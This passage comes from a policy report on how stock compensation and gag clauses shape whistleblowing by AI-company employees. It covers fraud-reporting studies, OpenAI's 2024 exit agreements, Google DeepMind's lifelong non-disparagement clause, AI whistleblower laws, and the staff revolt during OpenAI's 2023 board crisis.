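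Employees who spoke up risked both the value of their shares and their jobs. Share prices fell by an average of about 20% in the two days around the exposure. Of the employees who gave their names, 82% alleged that the company had fired them, forced them out or substantially changed their duties. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* counted dismissals separately and found unjust ones in 20% to 30% of its cases. At that rate, a researcher with $3 million of unvested stock would face an expected forfeiture of $600,000 to $900,000, two to three times the sum in the earlier example. Signing a petition is less dangerous than accusing an employer of a crime, so most objectors probably face a smaller risk.

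### Option grants at companies that misreported

Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, asked whether stock options discourage ordinary employees from exposing fraud. They identified 663 American companies whose shareholders had sued them over misreported finances between 1996 and 2011. The companies faced 784 cases covering 1,243 years of alleged misreporting, according to Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016). The control group was every company in ExecuComp, a database of executive pay, that faced no such allegation.

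Studies of this kind usually count everyone except a company's five best-paid executives as ordinary staff, as *Stock Option Plans for Non-Executive Employees* did, so the group can include vice-presidents as well as junior clerks. Call and colleagues measured grants as a percentage of the company's outstanding shares. A 2% grant at a company with 100 million shares therefore gives staff the right to buy two million. Posner (2016) summarised their main averages.

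| Companies | Options granted to ordinary staff, as a percentage of shares outstanding |
|---|---|
| Accused companies, before the misreporting | 2.17% |
| Accused companies, from the start of the misreporting to its discovery | 2.49% |
| Accused companies, after discovery | 1.67% |
| Control companies | 1.62% |
| Accused companies with an employee whistleblower | 1.37% |
| Accused companies without one | 2.44% |

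While misreporting, the accused companies granted about 54% more options than the controls and 15% more than they had before. (Morris (2017), in *Researchers Find Companies Issue More Stock Options When They're Committing Fraud*, gave the gap with the controls as 14%, but that figure fits the increase over the companies' own earlier grants.) Companies without a whistleblower granted 78% more than companies with one. Their staff also held more options in total, covering 6.14% of the shares compared with 3.47%.

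The table's average for all the accused companies, 2.49%, is higher than the averages for both groups that make it up, so the last two rows must use a different sample or period from the second. This does not undermine the comparison between those two rows, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact figures. The whistleblower group was also small, since Morris reported that whistleblowers had targeted only about 10% of the companies.

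### Whether the companies were buying silence

One of the study's co-authors told the *Wall Street Journal*, "Companies compensate you for not speaking up." On this reading, managers who are inflating profits give staff more options so that staff also gain from the inflated share price. The timing fits, because grants rose when the misreporting began and fell once it came to light.

Something else about these companies may have produced both the options and the fraud. *Stock Option Plans for Non-Executive Employees* found heavier use of options at companies that needed capital and had trouble raising it. Such companies also have a motive to overstate their profits to impress investors. Comparing each company with its own past removes the effect of permanent traits, such as its industry, but not the effect of a cash shortage that begins in the same year as the fraud. Grants could have fallen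 afterwards because staff no longer wanted options in a disgraced company. American accounting rules also changed in 2005, making options look more expensive in company accounts, and many companies cut back on them whether or not they had done anything wrong.

Optimism could explain the lack of whistleblowers. Scheetz, Wall and Wilson, in *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, cite research suggesting that companies pay in options when employees are too optimistic about the company's prospects. Such employees may not suspect fraud. They would resemble an evaluator who sincerely underestimates a danger, rather than one who knows the truth and is paid to hide it.

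Call and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence was "circumstantial", since they could not observe why anyone had stayed silent. In a discussion in the same issue of the journal, the accounting scholar Richard Sloan (2016) called it "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects". He found the pattern intriguing but wanted more research to rule out other explanations and establish what motivated the employees. According to Scheetz and colleagues, Sloan also thought it illogical that options would keep staff quiet, and suggested that managers' own incentives might have contributed.

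Arithmetic supports Sloan's doubt. At a company worth $2 billion with 5,000 ordinary employees, grants of 2.44% would give each employee options on $9,760 of shares, on average, compared with $5,480 for grants of 1.37%. The difference is about $4,300 of shares, and an option is worth less than the share it covers. Few people would conceal a crime for that. But if only 20 people knew about the fraud and managers gave them the whole difference, each would have options on about $1.07 million of shares, which is a serious bribe. Company averages don't show who received the options, so they can't distinguish between these two cases.

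The effect could also be larger than the sample shows, because the fraud group includes only companies that were caught. Any company whose grants kept employees quiet enough to hide its fraud would be in the control group, where its large grants would raise the average and narrow the gap.

Other studies have linked staff pay to the quality of company accounts. Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (2019), reported that companies which gave ordinary staff more options did more to make their results look better, for example by offering customers overly generous credit or producing more goods than they needed. The link was stronger at companies with fewer employees, where each person has more influence on the share price, and weaker at companies with more independent boards. Armstrong, Kepler and colleagues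 (2022), in *Rank-and-File Accounting Employee Incentives and Financial Reporting Quality*, found that financial reports were worse where accounting staff had contingent rather than fixed pay. Both results suggest that pay affects the conduct of employees below the top executives, but neither study measured whether those employees kept quiet about others' wrongdoing.

Ownership can also make employees more vigilant. Karimi (2025), in *Inside the Firm*, found fewer data breaches at companies where more staff took an active part in employee ownership plans, although the effect was weaker at large companies. A breach costs the owners money, so an employee with shares has a reason to point out a colleague's carelessness. But exposing a fraud usually costs the owners money too, at least at first. Equity may therefore encourage employees to report problems that threaten the company's value but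 discourage them from reporting wrongdoing that supports it.

### Experiments on the intention to report

In an experiment, researchers can vary people's equity while keeping everything else about the company the same. In *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards*, Rose, Brink and Norman (2018) compared restricted stock, which managers cannot sell until a later date, with stock they could sell freely. When whistleblowers could expect a large reward, managers with restricted stock were more likely to report wrongdoing. Without one, restricted stock could make a reporting system less effective.

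This might happen because managers who own stock lose money when fraud is exposed. If a manager has $1 million of stock and the price falls by 20%, the loss is $200,000. A manager with unrestricted stock can say nothing and sell before the fraud comes to light, though selling on inside information is illegal. A manager with restricted stock has to bear the loss whoever exposes the fraud. A $2 million reward for reporting it would more than cover the loss, but without a reward the manager has a financial reason to stay silent and hope that nobody finds out.

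Scheetz and colleagues varied the terms of stock options in an experiment with 211 people who had received options at work, most of them managers or executives. Participants read about a department manager who discovers that a superior is disguising expenses as assets to inflate profits. Options made up about 80% of the manager's yearly pay. In some versions a quarter of them vested the next day, and in others the first quarter vested in four years. The share price was $30. The options let the manager buy shares at $20 in some versions, which made the options valuable, and at $40 in others, which made them worthless for the time being. Participants then rated how likely they were to report the superior through an anonymous website, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely).

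| | Options worth using ($20) | Options not worth using ($40) |
|---|---|---|
| First options vest tomorrow | 6.04 | 5.45 |
| First options vest in four years | 5.49 | 5.80 |

The top left group was the most willing to report, though it should have been among the least willing if fear of losing valuable options kept people quiet. Its members may have wanted, as owners, to stop the fraud before it did more damage, or they may have planned to sell their stock before reporting. Among people whose options were about to vest, 65% said they would sell their stock after discovering the fraud, and 85% of those asked recognised this as insider trading.

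However, the differences between the groups are weak evidence. Vesting and price together accounted for under 2% of the variation in the answers. Scheetz and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. With the usual two-tailed test, the probability of an interaction at least this strong arising by chance is about 7%, just above the conventional 5% threshold. Adjusting for experience, self-interest and the wish to give a respectable answer lowers this to about 2%.

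They also compared the option holders, who averaged 5.69, with a control group of 216 people, who averaged 5.85. The difference was too small to rule out chance. Scheetz and colleagues took this as support for Sloan's view that options do not reduce whistleblowing by themselves, but the figures are compatible with a reduction of almost half a point. The researchers recruited the two groups separately instead of assigning people at random, and 57% of the control group had held stock options at some time.

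The anonymous website matters even more for AI staff. A person who can report anonymously runs little risk of dismissal, so the experiment mainly tested price exposure and gave little information about forfeiture cost, which is the larger of the two for most objectors. Clicking a 6 on a questionnaire is also much easier than reporting a real superior.

*Restricted Stock is on the Rise* (2022), a later paper by the same researchers, found that people at public companies were more willing to report fraud when their restricted stock took longer to vest, while people at private companies were more willing when it vested sooner. If that held for AI companies, slow vesting would discourage objectors more at OpenAI than at Google. The finding is weak evidence for that prediction because it concerns intentions to report fraud, but Rose and colleagues' results also suggest that slow vesting discourages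 staff who can neither sell their stock nor expect a reward.

### How far an AI dispute resembles a fraud

Exposing a fraud lowers the share price because the price was based on false information, whereas an objection to a weapons contract may hardly affect the price. A 20% fall would cost a researcher with a $5 million stake $1 million, 20 times the loss from the cancelled project in the earlier example, and one witness with documents may be able to cause such a fall. The fraud studies therefore probably overstate how much the risk of a lower share price deters petitioners, and are a better guide to the position of a safety evaluator.

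The effect of equity depends on who would bear the harm. Suppose that delaying a model would cut the company's value by 5%, while releasing it carries a 20% chance of an accident that would halve the company's value. The expected loss from release is 10%, so a researcher with $5 million in stock has a financial reason to speak up, losing $250,000 if a warning delays the release but an expected $500,000 by staying silent. If outsiders would bear most of the harm and an accident would cost the company only 10% of its value, the expected loss from release falls to 2%, or $100,000. The researcher would then do better financially by staying silent, although the danger to the public is the same.

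Employees who speak up also risk different losses depending on whether they hold options or shares. One employee might hold unvested options on $3 million of shares, with an exercise price of $20 and a share price of $25. That employee would lose a $600,000 gain if fired, or if the share price fell by 20%. A colleague with $3 million of unvested stock units would lose all $3 million if fired, but only $600,000 if the price fell by 20%. At companies that pay in stock units, as Google does, staff therefore have more reason to fear dismissal than a lower share price. Call and colleagues had data on options but not on how they vested, so their results cannot separate the fear of dismissal from the fear of a lower share price.

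AI researchers' stakes are also far larger than those in the fraud studies. At accused companies without a whistleblower, staff held options on about 6% of the shares, while OpenAI's employees owned roughly a quarter of their company after its 2025 reorganisation. Several million dollars of vested stock can be enough to live on and also a lot to lose, unlike a few thousand dollars of options. The fraud studies therefore do not test whether financial security outweighs the fear of losing more once stakes are large enough.

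The law also gives employees reasons to report fraud. Fraud is plainly illegal, and an employee who joins in or covers it up may face prosecution. Dyck and colleagues thought that avoiding legal liability benefited many whistleblowers more than money did. Under American law, people who expose fraud against the government can also claim 15% to 30% of the money recovered, and the successful claimants in the sample collected $46.7 million on average. Employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare, where such claims are common, and 14% elsewhere.

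A researcher who objects to a lawful weapons contract has no such reward to weigh against $3 million of unvested stock, and takes no legal risk by staying silent. Equity could therefore discourage this researcher more than it discourages a witness to fraud who has the same stake and the same risk of dismissal. Moral conviction may make up some of the difference. Chicago Booth Review's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes research in which moral concerns were a key driver of whistleblowing, and money could have been the sole motive in only one of the 30 cases in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office*. But people disagree far more about military AI or the risk of a new model than about whether fraud is wrong, which leaves more room for a researcher's financial interest to affect their judgement.

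The comparison with fraud is closest when an AI company lies to investors about its products. If a listed AI company knowingly published false safety results, an employee who exposed them could lower the share price sharply and might qualify for an SEC reward of 10% to 30% of the penalties. A colleague who thought the results were accurate and the model still too dangerous to release would have the same stock to lose but could not claim the reward.

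## Exit contracts, speech clauses and legal protection at AI companies

The fraud researchers could only infer that companies use stock to keep employees quiet, but OpenAI put this trade in its exit paperwork. Until May 2024, departing employees risked losing stock they had already earned if they refused to promise never to criticise the company.

A researcher with $2 million of vested stock and $3 million unvested would normally lose only the $3 million by quitting. Under OpenAI's terms, one who quit and refused to sign could lose all $5 million. This put at risk the vested stock that would normally cushion a departure, and long-serving staff, who usually have the most of it, had the most to lose.

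### How the exit agreement worked

OpenAI then gave staff equity as profit participation units, which entitled them to a share of future profits. The paperwork employees received when they joined required them to sign a "general release" within 60 days after leaving or lose their vested units. Few recruits gave the requirement much thought, because a general release is usually a waiver of legal claims.

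The document they received on leaving went much further, forbidding them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, even on the basis of public information. According to Whistleblower Network News, a former employee might have broken it by telling a friend that the company's latest research paper was poor. Even admitting that the agreement existed was a breach. Anyone who signed and later broke it could lose their vested equity too, so the threat lasted as long as they held any.

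Employees had little time to decide whether to sign. In two cases that the news site Vox examined, the offer expired after seven days, although OpenAI's rules allowed 60 days. When one person asked for another week, OpenAI resisted. A second asked for two more weeks, and a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". A week is a short time to find a lawyer, and most people signed.

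After one former employee consulted a lawyer, OpenAI told him that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed the exit contract. He might then have owned millions of dollars of stock and been unable to raise any money from it, even though OpenAI had not cancelled any of it. OpenAI changed its policy in June 2024 to let former employees sell on the same terms as current ones.

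A court might have refused to enforce the agreement, because a contract normally requires each side to give something and OpenAI was offering people equity they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider, called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual". But OpenAI could put pressure on former employees without winning a lawsuit, because it controlled both the units and their sale. A former employee who lost units would have had to sue to get them back.

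### What happened in May 2024

Vox revealed the agreement on 17 May 2024. OpenAI responded that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. When the reporter asked whether this was a change of policy, a spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

Sam Altman apologised the next day, writing that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop." He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said OpenAI had never used it and that he had not known about it.

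On 22 May Vox published documents that cast doubt on this account. According to the summary in Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, Altman, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon and former head of personnel Diane Yoon had signed papers containing the threat to equity. Chief operating officer Brad Lightcap had signed the agreement forbidding criticism.

Kwon's and Yoon's signatures are more damaging than Altman's. Altman signed the founding documents, dated 10 April 2023, of the company that held OpenAI's equity, and a chief executive may sign such documents without reading every clause. Kwon and Yoon had signed a separation letter in which one plain sentence stated that the recipient would lose their vested units unless they signed a release within 60 days. That is much harder to overlook. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about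 a month before the story broke. Even by his account, OpenAI knew about the problem for several weeks before it told former employees that their equity was safe.

The founding documents also allowed OpenAI, at its "sole and absolute discretion", to reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero. This could have deterred even employees who had no intention of leaving from raising objections, since they might have lost their vested equity if they were fired for it.

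Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI backed down on 23 May and was releasing most former employees from their promises not to criticise it. The main exception was for agreements in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. The company told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not cancel them, whether or not they had signed the agreement. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers.

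OpenAI said that it never took back vested equity, and nothing in the leaked documents contradicts this. The clause may still have done harm, because if the threat of losing equity had led every departing employee to sign and keep quiet, OpenAI would have had no reason to cancel any.

### What Daniel Kokotajlo risked

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts his vested equity at nearly $2 million. Early reports described it as money he had given up, and he seems to have thought so himself. He had taken a large risk, but the message of 23 May meant that he could keep the equity.

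He could not have known that when he decided. Let *V* be a person's vested equity, *p* the chance they see of the company cancelling it, and *F* the amount of money for which they would give up the freedom to speak. Leaving aside any dislike of risk, they will refuse to sign if

*F* > *p* × *V*.

A departing employee with $2 million of equity who valued the freedom to speak at $500,000 would refuse to sign only if they thought the chance of cancellation was below 25%. OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's units, so the true chance may have been low. But the agreement was secret, and departing employees could not easily find out what had happened to others.

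The secrecy clause also made a refusal unusually useful to other people. Everyone who signed had promised not to mention the agreement, but Kokotajlo was free to confirm what he had turned down. He alone took the risk, and former colleagues who had signed regained their freedom to speak.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic asked some departing employees to promise not to criticise it and to keep the promise secret, though it is not known to have threatened their vested equity. In July 2024 one of its co-founders said the company would not enforce these promises against people who raised safety concerns.

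### Google DeepMind's lifelong clause

Google DeepMind used employment contracts to restrict what staff could say, but did not make their stock depend on silence. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned on 20 October 2026 over Google's military contracts, made her employment contract public. Steinhorn reported that it barred employees for life from sharing negative opinions about DeepMind. Liguori said she had found no clause as restrictive at any other leading AI company.

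Colleagues in Britain then found similar wording in their own contracts, and dozens joined an internal discussion about it, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Google has not disclosed how many people the clause covers.

DeepMind put its clause in the employment contract, so recruits had to agree to it before they had seen the company from the inside, and they could not refuse it when they left. OpenAI employees could at least refuse the exit agreement, as Kokotajlo did, and by then they knew what they might want to criticise.

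Liguori had always been prepared to lose her job, but she told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that the risk of "being sued by Google is different". Dismissal would cost an employee future pay and unvested stock. An employee who is sued could also lose savings, including money from shares sold years before, so wealth gives less protection against a lawsuit than against dismissal. The threat of a lawsuit applies equally to employees who own no stock.

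Google's threat would have been harder to carry out than OpenAI's, because OpenAI could have withheld units without going to court. Google would have had to sue a former researcher in public, probably over a warning about weapons or safety, and prove its case. That may be why it retreated so quickly. Within about two weeks of the resignation, an executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving.

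Google also removed the lifelong restriction from new recruits' contracts, but *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reported on 5 November that existing contracts had not changed. Staff wanted it removed from those too, because a company can withdraw an assurance more easily than it can rewrite a signed contract. By 1 December, according to Steinhorn, Google was looking to amend the old contracts. Google's assurance covered only former employees, so current employees who criticise the company in public could still face discipline.

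A clause that a company never enforces can still keep people quiet if they do not know it will not be enforced. Neither OpenAI nor Google is known to have enforced its clause against anybody, yet most people leaving OpenAI signed, and the two DeepMind employees who discussed their contracts with the *Washington Post* insisted on anonymity. In Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google's complicity'* (2026), Liguori said that staff should distinguish between the limits they perceive and "the real boundaries".

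### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI released its former staff from their non-disparagement agreements, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven had worked at OpenAI, including Kokotajlo, and two at Google DeepMind. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Ordinary whistleblower law did not protect them, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

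Six of the 13 withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. By then OpenAI had promised not to cancel vested equity, but this did not protect current staff from being fired or losing unvested stock.

The letter made four demands. No leading company is known to have met all of them.

| Demand | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no retaliation through vested equity | OpenAI has largely met this for people who leave. Google has changed its contracts for new recruits but was still working on the old ones. Anthropic has said it will not enforce its old agreements against safety concerns. |
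| A verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body | California requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for safety staff. No company is known to offer a channel that reaches all three. |
| A culture of open criticism, in which staff may raise risks in public if they protect trade secrets | Staff at several companies do speak publicly about risks, but no company is known to have given them a general right to do so. |
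| No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed | No company is known to have agreed. |

The later demands are harder on companies than the earlier ones. A company that dropped a ban on criticism would get some bad publicity. Under the fourth demand, it would have to keep employing someone who had published its confidential information, and let their stock keep vesting. The signatories tried to limit this by accepting that people should first use an anonymous channel if an adequate one existed, and should not release confidential material unnecessarily. But an employee and a manager may well disagree about whether a channel has failed, and the letter named nobody to settle such disputes.

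A promise not to retaliate is also hard to verify. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denied. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and other employees may decide it is safer to say nothing.

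### What the law covers

Some American rules apply whatever an employee has signed. An SEC rule forbids companies to impede people from reporting possible breaches of securities law to the agency. Whistleblower Network News noted that the SEC had fined a privately held company under the rule, so being private would not have exempted OpenAI. The Defend Trade Secrets Act also lets people disclose trade secrets to a government agency in confidence to report a suspected breach of the law.

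An OpenAI employee who thought the company was deceiving investors could therefore have gone to the SEC despite the exit agreement, but one who thought it was lawfully building something too dangerous could not have relied on either rule. Newer laws and proposals partly fill this gap.

| Law | Who is covered | Which disclosures count | Can lost equity be recovered? | Is lawful but harmful work covered? |
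|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of the most advanced AI developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Reports of catastrophic danger or breaches of the act, made to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people in the company | The act does not mention equity. It provides for court orders and legal fees. | Only if it creates a catastrophic risk |
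| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill | Current and former employees and contractors | Reports of breaches of federal law, security lapses or a failure to deal with a serious danger, made to regulators, Congress or managers | Possibly, as damages. The bill also provides for reinstatement and double back pay. | Yes, if the danger is "substantial and specific" |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff | Reports of breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act since August 2026 | Probably. National law must provide full compensation. | Mostly not, though it covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule |
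| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Employees and many other workers, including those who have left | Information about crimes, breaches of legal duties, environmental damage or danger to health and safety, if disclosure is in the public interest | Yes, if a tribunal accepts it as a loss. Compensation has no upper limit. | Yes, if it endangers someone's health or safety |

### Who falls outside the protection

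California's SB 53 best protects safety evaluators. If an evaluator at Anthropic finds that a model could help people make biological weapons and managers ignore the finding, the law protects the evaluator for reporting it to the attorney general. It does not protect an engineer who trains the same model and hears about the danger informally, because managing risk is not part of the engineer's job. The engineer would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected illegality. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments to SB 53 had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards.

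The danger must also be very large. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological weapons attack or a model escaping its developer's control. Thousands of small harms in separate incidents do not count. The child-safety concerns of the executive OpenAI dismissed would probably not have qualified either.

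Objections to military work have even less protection in California. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the law does not protect a researcher who objects that a lawful Pentagon system will kill civilians, however many people might die. The EU's AI Act similarly exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes.

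The federal bill would do more for such a researcher, because it covers a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even if nobody has broken the law. The word "specific" may still exclude many concerns. A targeting system that mistakes ambulances for military vehicles in a test would be a specific danger. But a court might well find judgements about policy too general, such as the belief that companies should not build autonomous weapons, or that racing to build more powerful AI could end in disaster.

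British law is the most favourable of the four in this respect. Since the 1990s it has protected disclosures about danger to "any individual", including people abroad, whether or not the conduct is illegal. It also voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure. DeepMind's clause therefore could not lawfully have stopped Liguori from disclosing that a product was putting people's lives at risk, provided the disclosure met the law's conditions.

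But the act protects disclosures of information, while DeepMind's clause covered negative opinions. "This system failed a safety test in March" gives information, whereas "Google should not work with armies" is an opinion. Disclosures to the press must also meet stricter conditions than reports to an employer or regulator. The person must reasonably believe the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must usually have told the employer first or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. The act also does not protect someone who commits an offence by speaking, which could include revealing official secrets about a classified contract.

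EU law also protects some public disclosures, for example when authorities have failed to act on a report or the danger is imminent. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects an employee who goes to a newspaper. Employees in the United States, where most leading AI companies are based, therefore still depend largely on their employer's tolerance if they publicly warn about lawful work.

### Getting the stock back

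Even a protected employee may not recover everything they lose. The engineer in the earlier example lost $200,000 in salary and $3 million in unvested stock when dismissed. If a court treated the stock as neither pay nor damages, double back pay under the federal bill would be $400,000, an eighth of the total loss.

Reinstatement could solve the problem by letting the stock vest again, but few people would want to work for managers they had just sued. If the court awarded money instead, it would have to decide what the stock was worth. The forfeited shares would be worth $9 million if the price had tripled since the dismissal, but they might be worth very little if it had collapsed, perhaps because the warning was correct. Using the price on the day of dismissal would at least keep a whistleblower's compensation from depending on the company's later success.

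The engineer recovers damages only by winning the case. With a 40% chance of recovering the full $3 million, the expected loss on the stock falls to $1.8 million, not counting any legal fees that the court does not order the company to pay. The burden of proof therefore matters as much as the formula for damages. Under SB 53, an employee has to show only that the disclosure contributed to the dismissal. The company must then provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This would help someone in the position of OpenAI's safety executive, if the act covered the subject of their warning.

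Congress had not passed a whistleblower law for AI employees by August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged it to strengthen the proposals before it. In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers that September. Any that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

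Federal legislation could also reduce employees' existing protection. In June 2026 a House Republican and a House Democrat released a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If the final version overrode SB 53's whistleblower rules without replacing them, safety staff in California would have only the general law on reporting illegal conduct. On a typical four-year vesting schedule, a researcher hired at the start of the suspension would have three-quarters of their first grant by the time it ended.

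## When founders and whole workforces took sides: OpenAI and Anthropic

In November 2023 almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to resign unless the board brought back the chief executive it had just fired, and the board gave way within days. AI staff have never shown more leverage, which came from their numbers, since a company can't dismiss nearly everyone as it could a single critic. But they used it against the board, which was supposed to restrain the company, when many of them were hoping to sell stock at a very good price.

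### How OpenAI's staff defeated its board

At the time, OpenAI's board ran a nonprofit and owed its duty to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors. Ilya Sutskever, a director, co-founder and chief scientist, had been thinking about removing Sam Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters. At the outside directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

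On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, fired Altman. They explained only that he had been "not consistently candid" with the board (quoted in Field, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*). They also removed Greg Brockman from the board. He resigned from the company within hours, and three senior researchers followed.

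On Sunday the directors refused to take Altman back and appointed another interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, promised the same day to hire Altman, Brockman and any staff who wanted to join them. In a letter whose signatories included Sutskever, employees soon threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. They wrote that the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI", as quoted in *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*. By the end of Monday 747 of the 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*.

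At first the directors seemed ready to find out how many people would really leave. But even if only a quarter of the signatories had left, OpenAI would have lost about 187 people. Altman returned later that week, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board.

Microsoft's offer made the threat much harder to resist. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever later testified that Toner had disagreed, saying in effect that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. A board that believed this might have accepted losing its staff if that had ended their work. At Microsoft, however, they could have continued much of the same research outside the nonprofit's control.

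The directors sought another way out by discussing a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever recalled that the talks ended quickly because Anthropic saw practical obstacles.

The staff also had powerful allies. Investors were exploring legal action against the board, and Microsoft supplied the computers that OpenAI depended on. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible new directors and vetoed at least two, though he described their input as suggestions. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reported that one of the 14 later joined the board. The signatures were therefore not the only cause of the result. Microsoft and the investors would probably oppose employees who wanted to stop a profitable project.

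### Money

Staff had a financial reason to want Altman back. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, according to The Information. The previous sale had valued OpenAI at $29 billion, so stock worth $1 million then might now fetch nearly $3 million. The day after the dismissal, three former employees who had planned to sell said they expected the sale to fall through or the price to drop. By that night the sale looked safe again, as staff worked to bring Altman and Brockman back.

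The risk to their equity has little effect on most employees who sign petitions, but OpenAI's employees could lose far more from Altman's dismissal than they would from a cancelled contract. An employee with a $5 million stake who thought the dismissal would halve OpenAI's value would expect to lose $2.5 million if it stood. They would have supported the board's decision only if they thought it was worth more than that.

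Employees who signed the letter ran little risk of forfeiting their equity, because the board could not have fired 747 people without wrecking the company, and Microsoft had promised all of them jobs. Leaving, as they threatened to, would have cost them more, since they would have given up unvested stock and might have missed the sale.

Some employees admitted that money had influenced them. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) described Business Insider interviews in which one employee said that Altman was not the best chief executive but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake". A former employee called the threat to join Microsoft "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Many staff thought Microsoft was slow and bureaucratic and were relieved not to go, although insiders said they had been ready to leave for other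 AI companies.

People with a lot to lose may also have helped write the letter. Business Insider reported that longtime employees with the most influence and money at stake had drafted it, while a reporter for Fortune (2023) understood that a venture capital firm had helped. A few anonymous interviews and one reporter's understanding are not enough to establish how many of the 747 signed for financial reasons.

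*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, makes the fullest argument that equity was decisive. It calls employees and technology suppliers "superstakeholders" because an AI developer cannot do without them and they stand to gain enormously from its profits. OpenAI had protected its board from ordinary shareholders but had given equity to the people who could cripple the company by leaving. Employees on salary alone would normally prefer a safe, stable company, but equity gives them more reason to favour risky, profitable choices.

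This theory explains why staff might oppose a cautious board, but there is little evidence for it, and the chapter says it "can only speculate" about what happened. Because 97% signed, there is also almost no variation to study. The signatories almost certainly ranged from early employees with large stakes to recent recruits with no vested stock to sell. Nobody has published the stakes of the 23 who did not sign.

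Employees without stock would also have had reason to fear OpenAI's collapse, but they could have replaced their salaries quickly. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, publicly offered to match the pay of OpenAI's researchers. No such offer could easily replace vested stock in a company that might soon be worthless, so employees probably worried more about their stock than about their jobs.

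### Silence, fear and loyalty

Employees may also have signed because the board failed to explain itself. Their letter attacked the way the directors had dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification, and Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" about what Altman had failed to tell the board. Sutskever called the process rushed and the board inexperienced, and said he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

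The directors had feared Altman would defeat them if he learned of their plan, so they told very few people in advance. That secrecy helps explain why they were unprepared, but not why they said so little afterwards. Staff could see what the dismissal might cost them, but the directors gave them almost nothing to weigh against that loss.

The silence also limits what the case can show about employees' willingness to put safety before money. Bret Taylor, who became chair of the board, said in 2024 that an independent review had found the dismissal was not based on concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Toner, however, said that Altman had repeatedly given the board false information about safety processes. Either way, the directors did not tell staff about a specific danger and ask them to accept a financial loss to prevent it, so it is unknown how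 employees would have responded.

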